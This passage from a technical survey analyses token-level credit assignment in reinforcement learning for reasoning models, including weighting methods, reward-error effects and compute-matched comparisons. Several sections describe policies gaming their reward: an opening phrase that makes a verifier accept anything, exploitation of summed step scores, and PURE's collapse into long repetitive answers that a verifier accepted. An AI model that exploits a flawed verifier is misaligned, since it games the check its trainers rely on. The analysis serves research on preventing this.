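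### Surprising tokens

Surprisal, $-\log \pi(y_t)$, is high when the policy samples an improbable token. Its average at a given prefix equals the entropy, but the surprisal of a single token can be very different from that average. If the policy gives one digit a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. The second digit has a surprisal of 4.6, although sampling it is probably just a slip. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) compared the two signals in the same method and found surprisal less suitable, because it doesn't distinguish rare token choices from uncertain decisions.

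Weighting by surprisal can also bias the average update. An entropy weight depends only on the prefix, so before normalization it changes the size of the average update at a position but not its direction. Uniform credit is right on average because credit unrelated to the choice of token cancels out, and a weight that depends on the sampled token breaks this cancellation. Suppose a good step has just raised the value from 0.5 to 0.8, and the policy now picks a common word with probability 0.9 or an equally good rare one with probability 0.1. Under uniform credit, both words receive +0.3 on average, and the effects cancel. With raw surprisal as the weight, the rare word's log-odds get an average push of $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 \times (2.30 - 0.11) = +0.06$, although the choice made no difference.

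*STARE* (2026) uses surprisal to keep the policy's entropy stable. It changes the weights of the most surprising tokens, treating right and wrong answers separately. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) combines surprisal and entropy in one index, on the grounds that neither is enough alone.

Improbable tokens in right answers may be good ideas or accidents. To study the accidents, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in rewarded answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base during the first 50 updates. They found between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside such errors at each checkpoint. In one rewarded answer from a 4-billion-parameter model, the policy produced a broken table, Korean text and the word "Daisy" before it restated the problem and solved it, and uniform credit reinforced all of these tokens. If such tokens lower the chance of success, training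 still reduces their probability on average, but each one is so rare that the noise in its updates takes a long time to average out.

Their method, TACO, calculates a risk score for each token:

$$r_t = -\log \pi(y_t) - H_t - \log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the score is positive only if the surprisal exceeds the entropy by more than 4.6. In right answers, a positive score reduces the token's weight to $1 - 0.9\,(1 - e^{-r_t})$. For example, a token with a probability of 0.001 keeps about a fifth of its credit if the policy was nearly certain of a different token, but keeps all its credit if the entropy was 3. Tokens in wrong answers keep their full penalty, so the weights don't average to one.

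TACO's average score across eight benchmarks was 2.2 to 3.2 points higher than GRPO's for four models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, TACO scored 31.7% and GRPO scored 28.6%. Using only entropy to choose the tokens gave 28.5%.

*TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) is based on the opposite intuition, that where a right answer departs from the reference model, the departure is often the insight that solved the problem. It scores each token by multiplying the squared Hellinger distance between the model's next-token distribution and the reference model's by a power of the normalized entropy. A softmax with temperature 0.5 then turns the scores into weights with a mean of one. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 60.0% on AIME 2024 with TIDE and 50.0% with DAPO.

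The weights look too even to explain a ten-point difference. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, and only one other token is possible. The squared distance is 0.088, and the entropy is 0.056 when divided by its maximum for a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. If the power is 1, the token gets only 1% more weight in a correct answer than a token with a score of zero. Even without the entropy factor, it would get only 19% more. TIDE also averages the loss per answer, unlike DAPO, and Zhang and colleagues chose TIDE's settings on AIME 2024.

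### Attention flow

A transformer computes each token using attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, treat the attention that token $k$ pays to token $i$ as a link of strength $W_{ik}$, and trace which tokens connect the question to the final result. Working backwards, they compute how strongly each token reaches the result and rescale the links accordingly:

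$$h_i = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h_k, \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h_k}{h_i}$$

Tokens in the result have $h = 1$. If token 1 has links of 0.6 to token 2 and 0.4 to token 3, and those two reach the result with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1, then $h_1$ is 0.34 and 88% of the flow from token 1 goes through token 2. The method, FlowTracer, gives extra weight to the 40% of tokens with the most flow and adds 2.2% to 4.5% to training time.

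To test whether high-flow tokens matter, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in answers to grade-school problems and let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model regenerate the rest. The final result changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the least.

So the model relies on these tokens, but that doesn't make them decisive choices. Many are punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated variable names. A full stop that the policy was almost certain to write has an ideal credit near zero, however much later tokens draw on it, because credit compares a token with what the policy might have written instead. Blocking a token removes information from the answer and doesn't make that comparison.

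### Masking a span

Another way to measure reliance is to hide part of the reasoning and see how much less probable the stated result becomes. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace a span $s$, such as "23 + 45 = 68", with padding and compute

$$I(s) = \log P(a \mid x, r) - \log P(a \mid x, r_{-s})$$

where $a$ is the final result, $r$ the reasoning and $r_{-s}$ the reasoning with the span hidden. They rescale the scores of up to ten spans to weights between 0.5 and 4, and leave most other tokens at 1. They don't normalize the weights to a mean of one, so the update also changes in size.

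On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points over DAPO for three small models, with three seeds each. Only the largest gain was statistically significant. Reversing the weights, so that important spans counted least, left accuracy 0.3 to 1.8 points below DAPO's. Each training step took 32% to 74% longer.

Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important, while phrases such as "let x denote" were rarer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) replaced a sentence with a different one, let the model continue, and compared the distributions of final results. It found instead that planning and backtracking sentences mattered more than computation.

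Both findings can be true because hiding a step keeps the rest of the answer fixed, while resampling lets the rest change. Resampling is therefore closer to ideal credit. In the six-step answer, step 2 sets up the equation and earned a credit of +0.3, but hiding it gives a low score because step 3 still contains a copy of the equation. Hiding the last calculation removes the number that the policy was about to copy into its result, but if the policy could continue freely, it would often just redo the calculation.

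### Showing the policy the answer

A model's predictions also change when its prompt includes the correct answer, a reference solution or a comment on its work. With $c$ for the added text, the shift for a token is

$$z_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

OPPO uses this quantity to track values. Self-distillation methods train the policy to match the better-informed predictions. Both approaches assume that a positive shift marks a token that leads to the right answer.

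He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested this assumption by rescoring the same 400 answers under two opposed prompts. One described the solution as correct and flawless, the other as wrong and incoherent. If the prompts worked like knowledge of the outcome, they would shift a token's probability in opposite directions, because its ordinary probability lies between its probabilities given success and given failure. But among the tokens whose probabilities shifted noticeably under both prompts, 91.4% to 95.8% shifted in the same direction.

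Large shifts occurred mostly on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while digits and operators hardly shifted. Praise and abuse contain no information about the problem, so this prompt pair alone would be weak evidence against reference answers. But He and colleagues reached the same conclusion with three other pairs, including correct and incorrect reference solutions. In another test, they showed the policy the true answer and, for the tokens with the largest shifts, used the sign of the shift instead of the verdict's sign. This reversed the advantage for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but training collapsed within about 30 updates.

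Part of the shift is a change of style. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, explain that a model shown a full solution becomes more concise and confident, so training toward its predictions discourages checking and backtracking. Training away from them made answers longer until they hit the length limit. To cancel the shared change in style, they compare a correct solution with an incorrect one:

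$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c_{+}, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, c_{-}, y_{<t})}$$

This value replaces the outcome advantage, and accuracy improved in all three settings tested. In *Shuffled OPSD* (2026), self-distillation worked well even when the reference solution didn't match the problem and the problem's words were out of order, which is another reason to be cautious about where gains come from.

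He and colleagues instead use the size of the shift as a warning. Their method lowers the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20% and rescales the weights to a mean of one. Averaged over five benchmarks, it beat GRPO by 4.7 points with Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points with Qwen3-4B. However, raising the weight of the same tokens by up to 20% also beat GRPO. The gain may therefore depend less on which tokens get more credit than the method's rationale suggests.

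### Separate weights for separate rewards

The same comparison has a clearer meaning when each verifier checks only a small part of the answer. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models on several rewards at once, such as the format of a database query, whether it runs, and whether it returns the right result. For each reward $k$, they run the finished answer through the policy twice, once with the information that all the verifiers use and once without that of verifier $k$. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two predictions gives the token's relevance $q_{k,t}$, and the weight is

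$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the average relevance in the answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, a token three times as relevant as average gets a weight of 2. Only the size of the change matters, and each reward keeps its own sign. When a query used a table called "telefone" that didn't exist, the penalty for failing to run fell mainly on that name, while the tags kept their credit for correct formatting.

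On database queries, the method averaged 68.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 73.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 67.3% and 71.6% for a baseline that applied each reward's advantage equally to all tokens. The smaller model's 1.3-point gain is less than the baseline's standard deviation of 1.7 points.

Rubrics extend the idea to agents. In *Using Experience Twice*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the policy compare eight attempts at a task and write four rubrics, each a set of criteria for good behavior. A separate model scores the attempts against each rubric, and the method keeps the one whose scores best match the rewards. It then adds 0.01 times the shift $z_t$ to the token's advantage, so an answer's total credit can change. Even a twentyfold rise in a token's probability adds only 0.03, compared with outcome advantages of around 1. Success on ALFWorld, a set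 of simulated household tasks, was still 12.1 points higher than with GRPO for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter one.

### Gradients through a reward model

If the trainer already has a reward model that scores a whole answer or step, it can estimate how much each token contributed to the score. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the drop in the score $R$ when a padding token takes its place. To avoid a separate pass for every token, they use the gradient:

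$$I_t \approx \nabla_{e_t} R^{\top}(e_t - e_{\varnothing})$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, and $e_{\varnothing}$ is the padding token's embedding. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for all tokens. The estimate can fail when the score is close to its limit. If removing a token lowers a logistic score from 0.99 to 0.27, the gradient estimate may be only 0.04, because the curve is almost flat at the top. The measure also reflects the reward model's errors, since it describes what that model responds to.

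Their method, P2T, turns influence into a token reward, which it multiplies by a constant and adds to the outcome advantage:

$$R_t = R + \omega R\,\frac{e^{I_t}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}$$

The paper states that these token rewards add up to $R$, but for $N$ tokens they add up to $(N + \omega)R$. The first term of the token reward is the same for every token. In a 500-token answer with $\omega = 1$, the second term averages a five-hundredth of the first, so the method would mostly give every token the answer's overall score.

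Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.9% over five benchmarks when trained with P2T, compared with 45.6% with the outcome reward alone. Another model averaged 40.7% with P2T and 36.0% with PRIME's implicit rewards. A fairer test of the attribution would compare P2T with a run that spreads the same reward model's score evenly across tokens.

### Showing that placement matters

Most of these gains are reported in the papers that propose the methods, and few of the baselines were tuned for the comparison. Lou and colleagues took each competitor's settings from its original paper. Zhang and colleagues held the training budget and sampling settings fixed, and He and colleagues used one learning rate for all methods. These choices keep the runs comparable but don't show how well uniform credit could do if tuned. Tuning matters because uneven weights can change the effective size of an update. CreditFilter's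 updates moved the policy up to 2.3 times as far in KL divergence as uniform ones, so a uniform baseline with a higher learning rate would be useful.

A trainer can first check whether the weights vary. Lafuente-Mercado uses the effective-token ratio, which is 1 divided by the mean of the squared weights when the weights average 1. The ratio is 1 for uniform credit and 0.1 if a tenth of the tokens share all the credit equally. Lafuente-Mercado warns that some signals become uninformative under LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, because the policy stays so close to the reference model. Normalization can then produce nearly uniform weights or magnify tiny differences into a few arbitrary peaks.

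Shuffling the weights tests whether they fall on the right tokens. Baumann and colleagues randomly permuted the token advantages within each answer while training Qwen3-4B on a word-sorting puzzle, which changes only which token gets which value. At step 50, training accuracy was 62.2% with shuffled advantages and 85.5% with the originals. Averaging the advantages over windows of ten tokens slowed learning only slightly, but averaging over the whole answer stopped it. The whole-answer result is harder to interpret, because the positive and negative values nearly cancel and leave little signal of any kind.

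Misplaced weights add noise, so a shuffled run can't replace a run with uniform credit. The table compares the random controls for two methods with both alternatives.

| Method and model | Weights as designed | Random placement | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span masking, Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Span masking, Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Span masking, Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
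| TACO, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.7% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

Random placement did worse than uniform credit in three of the four rows, so a comparison with random weights alone would usually overstate the benefit. The control for span masking also changes more than a shuffle would, because Khandoga and colleagues drew a new weight between 0.5 and 4 for every token, which raises the average weight to 2.25 and breaks up the spans. TACO's control reduced the credit of the same number of tokens by the same amounts as TACO itself.

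At step 50 of Baumann and colleagues' shuffling experiment, answers averaged 12,200 tokens with the original advantages and 6,100 with the shuffled ones. Placing the advantages on the correct tokens clearly changed what the policy learned, but some of the higher accuracy may have come from reasoning for twice as long.

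## How reward errors, answer length and token credit combine

The harm from a reward error depends on how the trainer converts rewards into token credit and on the answer's length in tokens. Much of the argument rests on derivations because few experiments have tested these factors together.

### One random error under different credit rules

Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time ($p = 0.5$), and the verifier randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Youden's $J$, which is 1 minus both error rates, is then 0.7. Part of the variance of the observed reward $\tilde{R}$ reflects correctness, and the rest comes from the errors:

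$$\text{Var}(\tilde{R}) = \underbrace{J^2 p(1-p)}_{0.1225} + \underbrace{p\,\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}_{0.125}$$

Uniform credit gives every token the same advantage, so the reward errors add an average of 0.125 to each token's squared credit. The total they add grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

Exact value differences avoid this. The value of a prefix is the expected verdict, $\text{FPR} + JV$, where $V$ is the true chance of success. Random errors average out, the false-positive rate cancels in the difference, and every credit is multiplied by $J$, so the slip in the six-step answer gets −0.42 instead of −0.6. An individual error enters only with the verdict, so its noise falls entirely on the last token, usually the end marker. That token has almost no gradient if the policy was nearly certain to write it.

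A critic with generalized advantage estimation lies between these two cases. The error reaches a token $k$ positions from the end with weight $\lambda^k$. The table shows the errors' total contribution to an answer's squared credit when predictions are exact.

| Credit rule | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | 125 | 1,250 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 1$ | 125 | 1,250 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 1.3 | 1.3 |
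| Value differences ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

When token credit is computed from exact values, random reward errors shrink the useful part of the credit and most of its noise by the same factor, and AdamW largely cancels this shrinkage. Under uniform credit, the errors shrink the useful part but leave the noise about the same, so training requires about twice as many answers (a factor of $1/J^2$).

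Values estimated from sampled continuations lose most of this protection, because the same faulty verifier grades the continuations. A true change of 0.1 is measured as 0.07, and distinguishing it from zero takes about 400 continuations per cut instead of 200. A learned critic should be less affected, because fitting it to many verdicts averages out the errors, as long as it doesn't memorize individual verdicts.

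Splitting a single reward among tokens offers no such protection. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), for example, divides one reward among sentences and then among tokens, but the sign of every token's advantage still comes from the reward for the whole answer. If that reward is wrong, training pushes every token with nonzero weight in the wrong direction.

### A false positive in a group of wrong answers

If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a perfect verifier produces no update. A verifier with a 5% false-positive rate has a $1 - 0.95^8 = 34\%$ chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each.

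If the trainer averages over all tokens, this answer's weight in the update also depends on its length. Suppose it has 4,000 tokens and the other seven answers have 500 each. It then holds 53% of the tokens, and the positive terms outweigh the negative ones by eight to one. If the trainer instead averages within each answer first, the positive and negative terms are equal in size, and the accepted answer has an eighth of the weight.

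If the error is random, the verifier is equally likely to accept the long answer or any one of the short answers, so the long answer's average advantage is zero. The false positive adds noise without favoring length. But if the long answer is three times as likely to be accepted as each short one, its average advantage in groups with one false positive is +0.53, while each short answer averages −0.08. The update favors the long answer, and averaging over tokens applies that preference to 4,000 tokens.

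Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse. Without the division, the false positive would get an advantage of +0.875, 1.75 times that of a right answer in a half-right group. The division raises this ratio to 2.65. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that it also gives the gradient a noise floor inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for the prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation is especially risky with continuous reward-model scores. If eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only by small random errors, the division enlarges those differences to advantages with a magnitude of about one. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved quality and diversity with a noisy reward model, but made little difference in mathematics with reliable rewards of 0 and 1. Similarly, in *Prompt Dominance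 and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), four changes to GRPO's normalization produced average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7% for a small model on grade-school problems.

The same division may explain a surprising result from Plesner and colleagues. Each of their programs faced three unit tests, and its reward was the share it passed. The final validation reward was 0.884 without errors, 0.863 with all the results flipped for 10% of programs, and 0.852 with 10% of individual test results flipped. The reward was lowest with individual flips, even though each one changes a program's reward by only 1/3. In a group of eight perfect programs, individual flips change at least one of the 24 test results 92% of the time, while whole-program flips affect the group 57% of the time. The division then scales the small changes up to the size of large ones. The difference between the two noisy settings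 may also be chance, because each had only two runs.

### How finer credit treats an exploit

Verifier errors that follow a pattern don't average out of the values. Suppose the policy solves a problem 30% of the time and opens 5% of its answers with a phrase that makes the verifier accept anything. The value is 1 after the phrase and 0.3 after any other opening, so it is 0.335 before the opening. Credit computed from exact value differences is then +0.665 for the phrase and zero for every token after it.

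Uniform credit also gives the phrase +0.665, along with every other token in the answer, so the expected push toward the phrase is the same under both rules. Finer credit removes the noise from the other tokens. Because all tokens share the model's parameters and AdamW takes smaller steps when recent gradients are large, removing that noise can let the same push produce a larger step. Finer credit can therefore teach an exploit faster for the same reason that it can teach good reasoning faster.

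Token weights can also change the expected update. If the policy is uncertain how to open its answer and an entropy rule gives that position a weight of 3, the opening phrase spreads three times as fast at first. A weight below 1 would slow its spread.

No experiment discussed so far has compared how quickly the same verifier exploit spreads under uniform credit and under credit based on value differences. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues. Their policies collapsed at step 25 when the trainer summed the step scores, but began exploiting the scores only around step 270 when it used the minimum. The credit rule can therefore change the speed of exploitation about tenfold, although sums and minima also reward different behavior.

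### Errors in step scores

A process reward model can make an error at every step, and how the trainer combines the scores determines whether these errors add up. The table shows how a step's return changes with a constant bias of +0.05 and with independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the sum and the minimum, the step shown is the first. For the difference rule, it is a later one, because the score before the first step is fixed at zero.

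| Rule | Bias, 5 steps | Bias, 20 steps | Random errors, 5 steps | Random errors, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +0.25 | +1.00 | spread of 0.22 | spread of 0.45 |
| Minimum | +0.05 | +0.05 | lower by 0.12 on average | lower by 0.19 on average |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | spread of 0.14 | spread of 0.14 |

A bias of $b$ in each step score adds $Tb$ to the sum of $T$ scores but only $b$ to their minimum, and subtracting the group mean removes that shift. Random errors strengthen the minimum's penalty on extra steps. Independent, normally distributed errors lower the expected minimum by about 1.2 standard deviations with five steps and 1.9 with twenty. If every step deserves 0.8 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected minimum is 0.68 for five steps and 0.61 for twenty, even though the extra steps are sound.

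*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect of such errors by training against imperfect step verifiers and comparing the results with those from an exact one. Runs without added errors ended with a true reward of about 0.87. Random errors at rates of 5%, 15% and 30% reduced this to 0.82, 0.68 and 0.64. In one run, the policy started at 0.73, so the two higher rates may have left it worse than before training, which shrinking the advantage by a positive factor would not explain.

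In the same experiments, errors that preserved the ranking of answers were mostly harmless. A run trained with a language-model judge that scored answers slightly too low ended at 0.865, level with the runs that used the exact verifier. This is expected, because a constant shift in scores cancels out when the trainer compares answers with one another.

Another kind of error is assigning a score to the wrong step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on simulated household tasks by shuffling the scores among the steps. Success fell from 96.9% to 88.5%. Credit based only on the whole attempt gave 85.9%. Most of the benefit of finer credit therefore depended on scoring the right steps, but even shuffled scores did 2.6 points better than whole-attempt credit.

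Scoring fewer tokens can reduce reward errors. In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to mark good and poor passages in an answer. They report that precise labels on about 30% of tokens worked better than labels on 70%, because many of the extra labels fell on style or irrelevant words. On summaries, though, only 58% of the tokens their reward model marked as poor were also labeled poor in the reference annotations.

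Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, derive how much weight a noisy token estimate should get when training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To minimize the noise at a fixed total signal, the weight should be proportional to

$$\frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's true reward and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of its estimate. A token whose estimate has twice the standard deviation gets a quarter of the weight. In their data, the variance was higher where the reference model was less certain, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Entropy methods give those same positions more weight because important choices can occur there. The two ideas conflict only if the trainer has to estimate each token's credit separately, since uncertain positions then have both the largest possible credits and the least reliable estimates.

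### Errors that depend on length

Reward errors can affect long answers more even when the error rate is the same for all answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in nearly all the models it examined, even among answers far below the length limit. False positives therefore tend to reward long answers, and false negatives tend to penalize short ones. In the original four-answer example, the wrong answers average 800 tokens and the right ones 400, so a random false positive changes the credit of twice as many tokens, on average, as a random false negative.

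The error rate can also rise with length. In *OSReward* (2026), language-model judges evaluated agents that operate a computer. For attempts longer than 16 steps, the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37, because the last five screenshots weren't enough to confirm that a long task was complete. If the same rates applied during training, an agent that was going to fail would gain 0.17 in expected reward by continuing past step 16. Value differences would assign this gain to the actions that prolonged the attempt.

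Judges can miss errors in long mathematical solutions too. In *ScalePRM* (2025), 60% of the reward came from a judge's verdict on the answer and 40% from the average step score. The reward and the number of steps rose together, and the judge found only a few of the wrong steps in long solutions. Averaging rewards padding even when the judge makes no errors. If a solution with two wrong steps is padded from ten steps to forty with correct ones, its average step score rises from 0.80 to 0.95, which adds 0.06 to the total reward.

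However, longer answers do not prove that a judge is lenient. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), average length on legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900 under every judge tested. In a run on medical questions, the average fell from 808 tokens to about one. Zhu and Kang found that wrong labels can also shorten reasoning.

### Right answers that run out of room

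Masking truncated answers, instead of marking them wrong, helps when the length limit is short but can hurt when it is long. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), masking helped clearly at 8,000 tokens and less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000, and hurt at 32,000. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, also found a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 masking had little benefit and led to longer answers. A longer limit cuts off fewer sound answers, so a larger share of the penalties for truncation falls on answers that were never going to finish.

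Accuracy among finished answers can be misleading in these runs. In the first training stage described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), overall accuracy rose while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply for about 100 steps. This could happen if the policy learned to finish answers to harder problems. For example, if the share of answers that finish rises from 50% to 80% while accuracy among them falls from 60% to 50%, overall accuracy rises from 30% to 40%.

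Masking can cause the opposite problem when the trainer uses a critic. *EasyPPO* (2026) removed truncated answers from the updates of both the policy and the critic. Reward among finished answers rose, but nearly all answers eventually hit the limit. The training was maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{finished}] = \frac{P(\text{finished and right})}{P(\text{finished})}$$

A policy that finishes 20% of its answers and gets 95% of those right solves only 19% of problems, yet it scores better on this measure than one that finishes 90%, gets 60% of those right and solves 54%. To fix this, *EasyPPO* masks truncated answers in the policy's update but keeps them in the critic's training data. The critic then predicts a low value for prefixes that are unlikely to finish, so the policy gets credit for finishing. Counting truncated answers as zeros in GRPO's group mean has a similar effect, because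 it gives finished correct answers more credit.

### PURE's collapse

One run of PURE, which trains on the worst step score, collapsed abruptly when the verifier began to accept long, repetitive answers. In this run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and used a verifier on a tenth of the problems. Until training step 360, the wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than the right ones, and training remained stable. At step 361, some of the accepted answers hit the length limit of 8,192 tokens or were highly repetitive. Reward and accuracy had fallen sharply by step 365, within five gradient steps.

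A false positive may change the model unusually strongly when the answer is repetitive. He and colleagues measured gradient variance in ordinary answers, where it grows roughly in proportion to length. In a repetitive answer, the same tokens repeatedly follow similar text, so their gradients may point in nearly the same direction. The gradients from 400 repetitions of a phrase would add up to 400 times the size of one if they were aligned, but only about 20 times if they were unrelated. The actual effect would be less extreme because repeated tokens also become highly probable, which makes each gradient smaller.

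Cheng and colleagues conclude that the false positives caused the collapse. The timing supports this, but wrong answers also became longer and more repetitive at about the same time, so the policy may have started to ramble for another reason. Giving detected repetitive answers a reward of 0 didn't help much, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the policy switching to near-synonyms that the detector missed. A run with the same settings and a verifier that rejected all such answers would test their conclusion better.

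### Experiments that vary two factors

Very few experiments vary even two of the three factors together, and none of these varies reward errors, answer length and the credit rule at once. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to search for evidence, using a form of step credit that faulty verdicts could distort badly. Their method restores the state before an action, tries the action and an alternative, and lets the same policy finish both attempts. A predictor supplies an estimate $d$ for every action, and a replay with selection probability $q$ corrects it:

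$$\hat{\Delta} = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the two final scores, and $S$ is 1 if the action was replayed and 0 otherwise. On two question-answering benchmarks, the method scored 4.2 and 3.9 points higher than a baseline that had the same replay access but didn't correct its predictions this way. The rewards came from reference answers and evidence labels, so the comparison doesn't test faulty verdicts, but dividing by $q$ could magnify their effect on the estimated credit. If the method replays an action with probability 0.05, one wrong verdict changes $D$ by 1 and the estimated credit by 20 before any clipping. Finer credit can therefore amplify random errors when the estimate relies on a few heavily weighted samples.

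*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with VEPO, a method that encourages variety among valid answers, at several reward error rates over three seeds and six benchmarks. VEPO led by 2.2 points with clean rewards and by 2.0 to 2.1 points with false positives or false negatives at rates of 5% or 10%. At 10%, false positives lowered GRPO's score by 1.6 points and false negatives lowered it by 0.6. But VEPO changes what the policy explores and doesn't estimate the credit of individual steps, so these results give little evidence about how reward errors affect finer-grained credit assignment.

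*How Much, Then Where* (2026) compared finer credit with credit spread evenly over an attempt at a simulated household task. The gain from finer credit rose from 0.4 points for attempts of up to five actions to 5.6 points for those of 21 or more. Longer attempts left more room for improvement, but that explains only part of the trend, because finer credit also removed a larger share of failures among the longest attempts (32%) than among the shortest (7%). The results come from one seed and don't include reward errors.

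El Mansouri and colleagues varied the rate of reward errors under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which both assign credit uniformly across tokens. The main studies by Singh and colleagues compared many credit rules but did not vary the rate of reward errors.

Future experiments will need several runs per setting, because random rewards can change a policy substantially even though they contain no information about correctness. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. When they came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. An experimenter who ran each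 setting once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the credit rule.

The table sets the main errors against four credit rules. Entries marked "measured" have support from training runs, and the rest are derivations.

| Error | Uniform credit | Exact value differences | Sum of step scores | Minimum of step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | useful credit shrinks by $J$; noise reaches every token | all credits shrink by $J$; the noise falls on the last token | noise grows with the square root of the number of steps | longer answers get lower returns |
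| Constant bias | cancels in the group mean | cancels | extra steps earn more | cancels in the group mean |
| Exploitable pattern | the trigger spreads (measured) | the trigger gets the credit and may spread faster | high-scoring steps multiply; early collapse (measured) | a harmless opening with no solution can score well (measured) |
| More false positives in long answers | favors length, especially with a mean over tokens | credits the choices that prolong the answer | adds to the reward for extra steps | missed mistakes raise the lowest score |
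| Right answers cut off | penalizes the whole answer; masking helps at short limits (measured) | penalizes the steps that make finishing less likely | no effect unless the trainer adds a verdict | no effect unless the trainer adds a verdict |

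## Testing whether finer credit is worth its cost

Finer credit nearly always takes extra compute, whether for more generated text, a second network or more passes over each answer. A trainer could spend the same compute on more updates with plain GRPO, so finer credit is worth using only if it improves the model more than those updates would. Singh and colleagues tested this with 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models. They preregistered each study, fixing its hypotheses and main comparisons before the runs.

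### Two budgets

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with numeric answers and limited each generated answer to 380 tokens. To compute the Monte Carlo reward, the trainer cuts an answer at five fixed positions and samples four continuations from each cut. It scores the continuations to estimate the value at each cut, then discards them. It then adds each segment's change in estimated value to the answer's GRPO advantage.

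A continuation from an evenly spaced cut is on average half as long as the answer, so five cuts with four continuations each produce ten times as much text as the answer. That is 91% of all generated tokens, the same share that Singh and colleagues measured. A budget of 12.25 million tokens was enough for 50 updates with the Monte Carlo reward and 584 with GRPO.

The Monte Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of tokens. Only the second comparison accounts for the extra tokens the Monte Carlo reward uses.

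Methods that use the same number of tokens can also take different amounts of time. Inference software generates continuations efficiently in large batches, while GRPO spends 61% of its time on updates. Using up the token budget took 0.14 hours with the Monte Carlo reward and 0.43 hours with GRPO. When GRPO was also stopped at 0.14 hours, it still led by 7.8 points. The table shows how the number of continuations per cut changed the result in twelve new runs per setting.

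| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Versus GRPO at equal updates | At equal tokens | At equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The short length limit enlarges these gaps. About three quarters of the untrained model's answers reached the limit, and much of the early improvement therefore came from learning to finish in time. By the end of training, 22% of answers still reached the limit with GRPO, compared with 67% with four continuations per cut. When the limit was 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points.

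### More time and cheaper estimates

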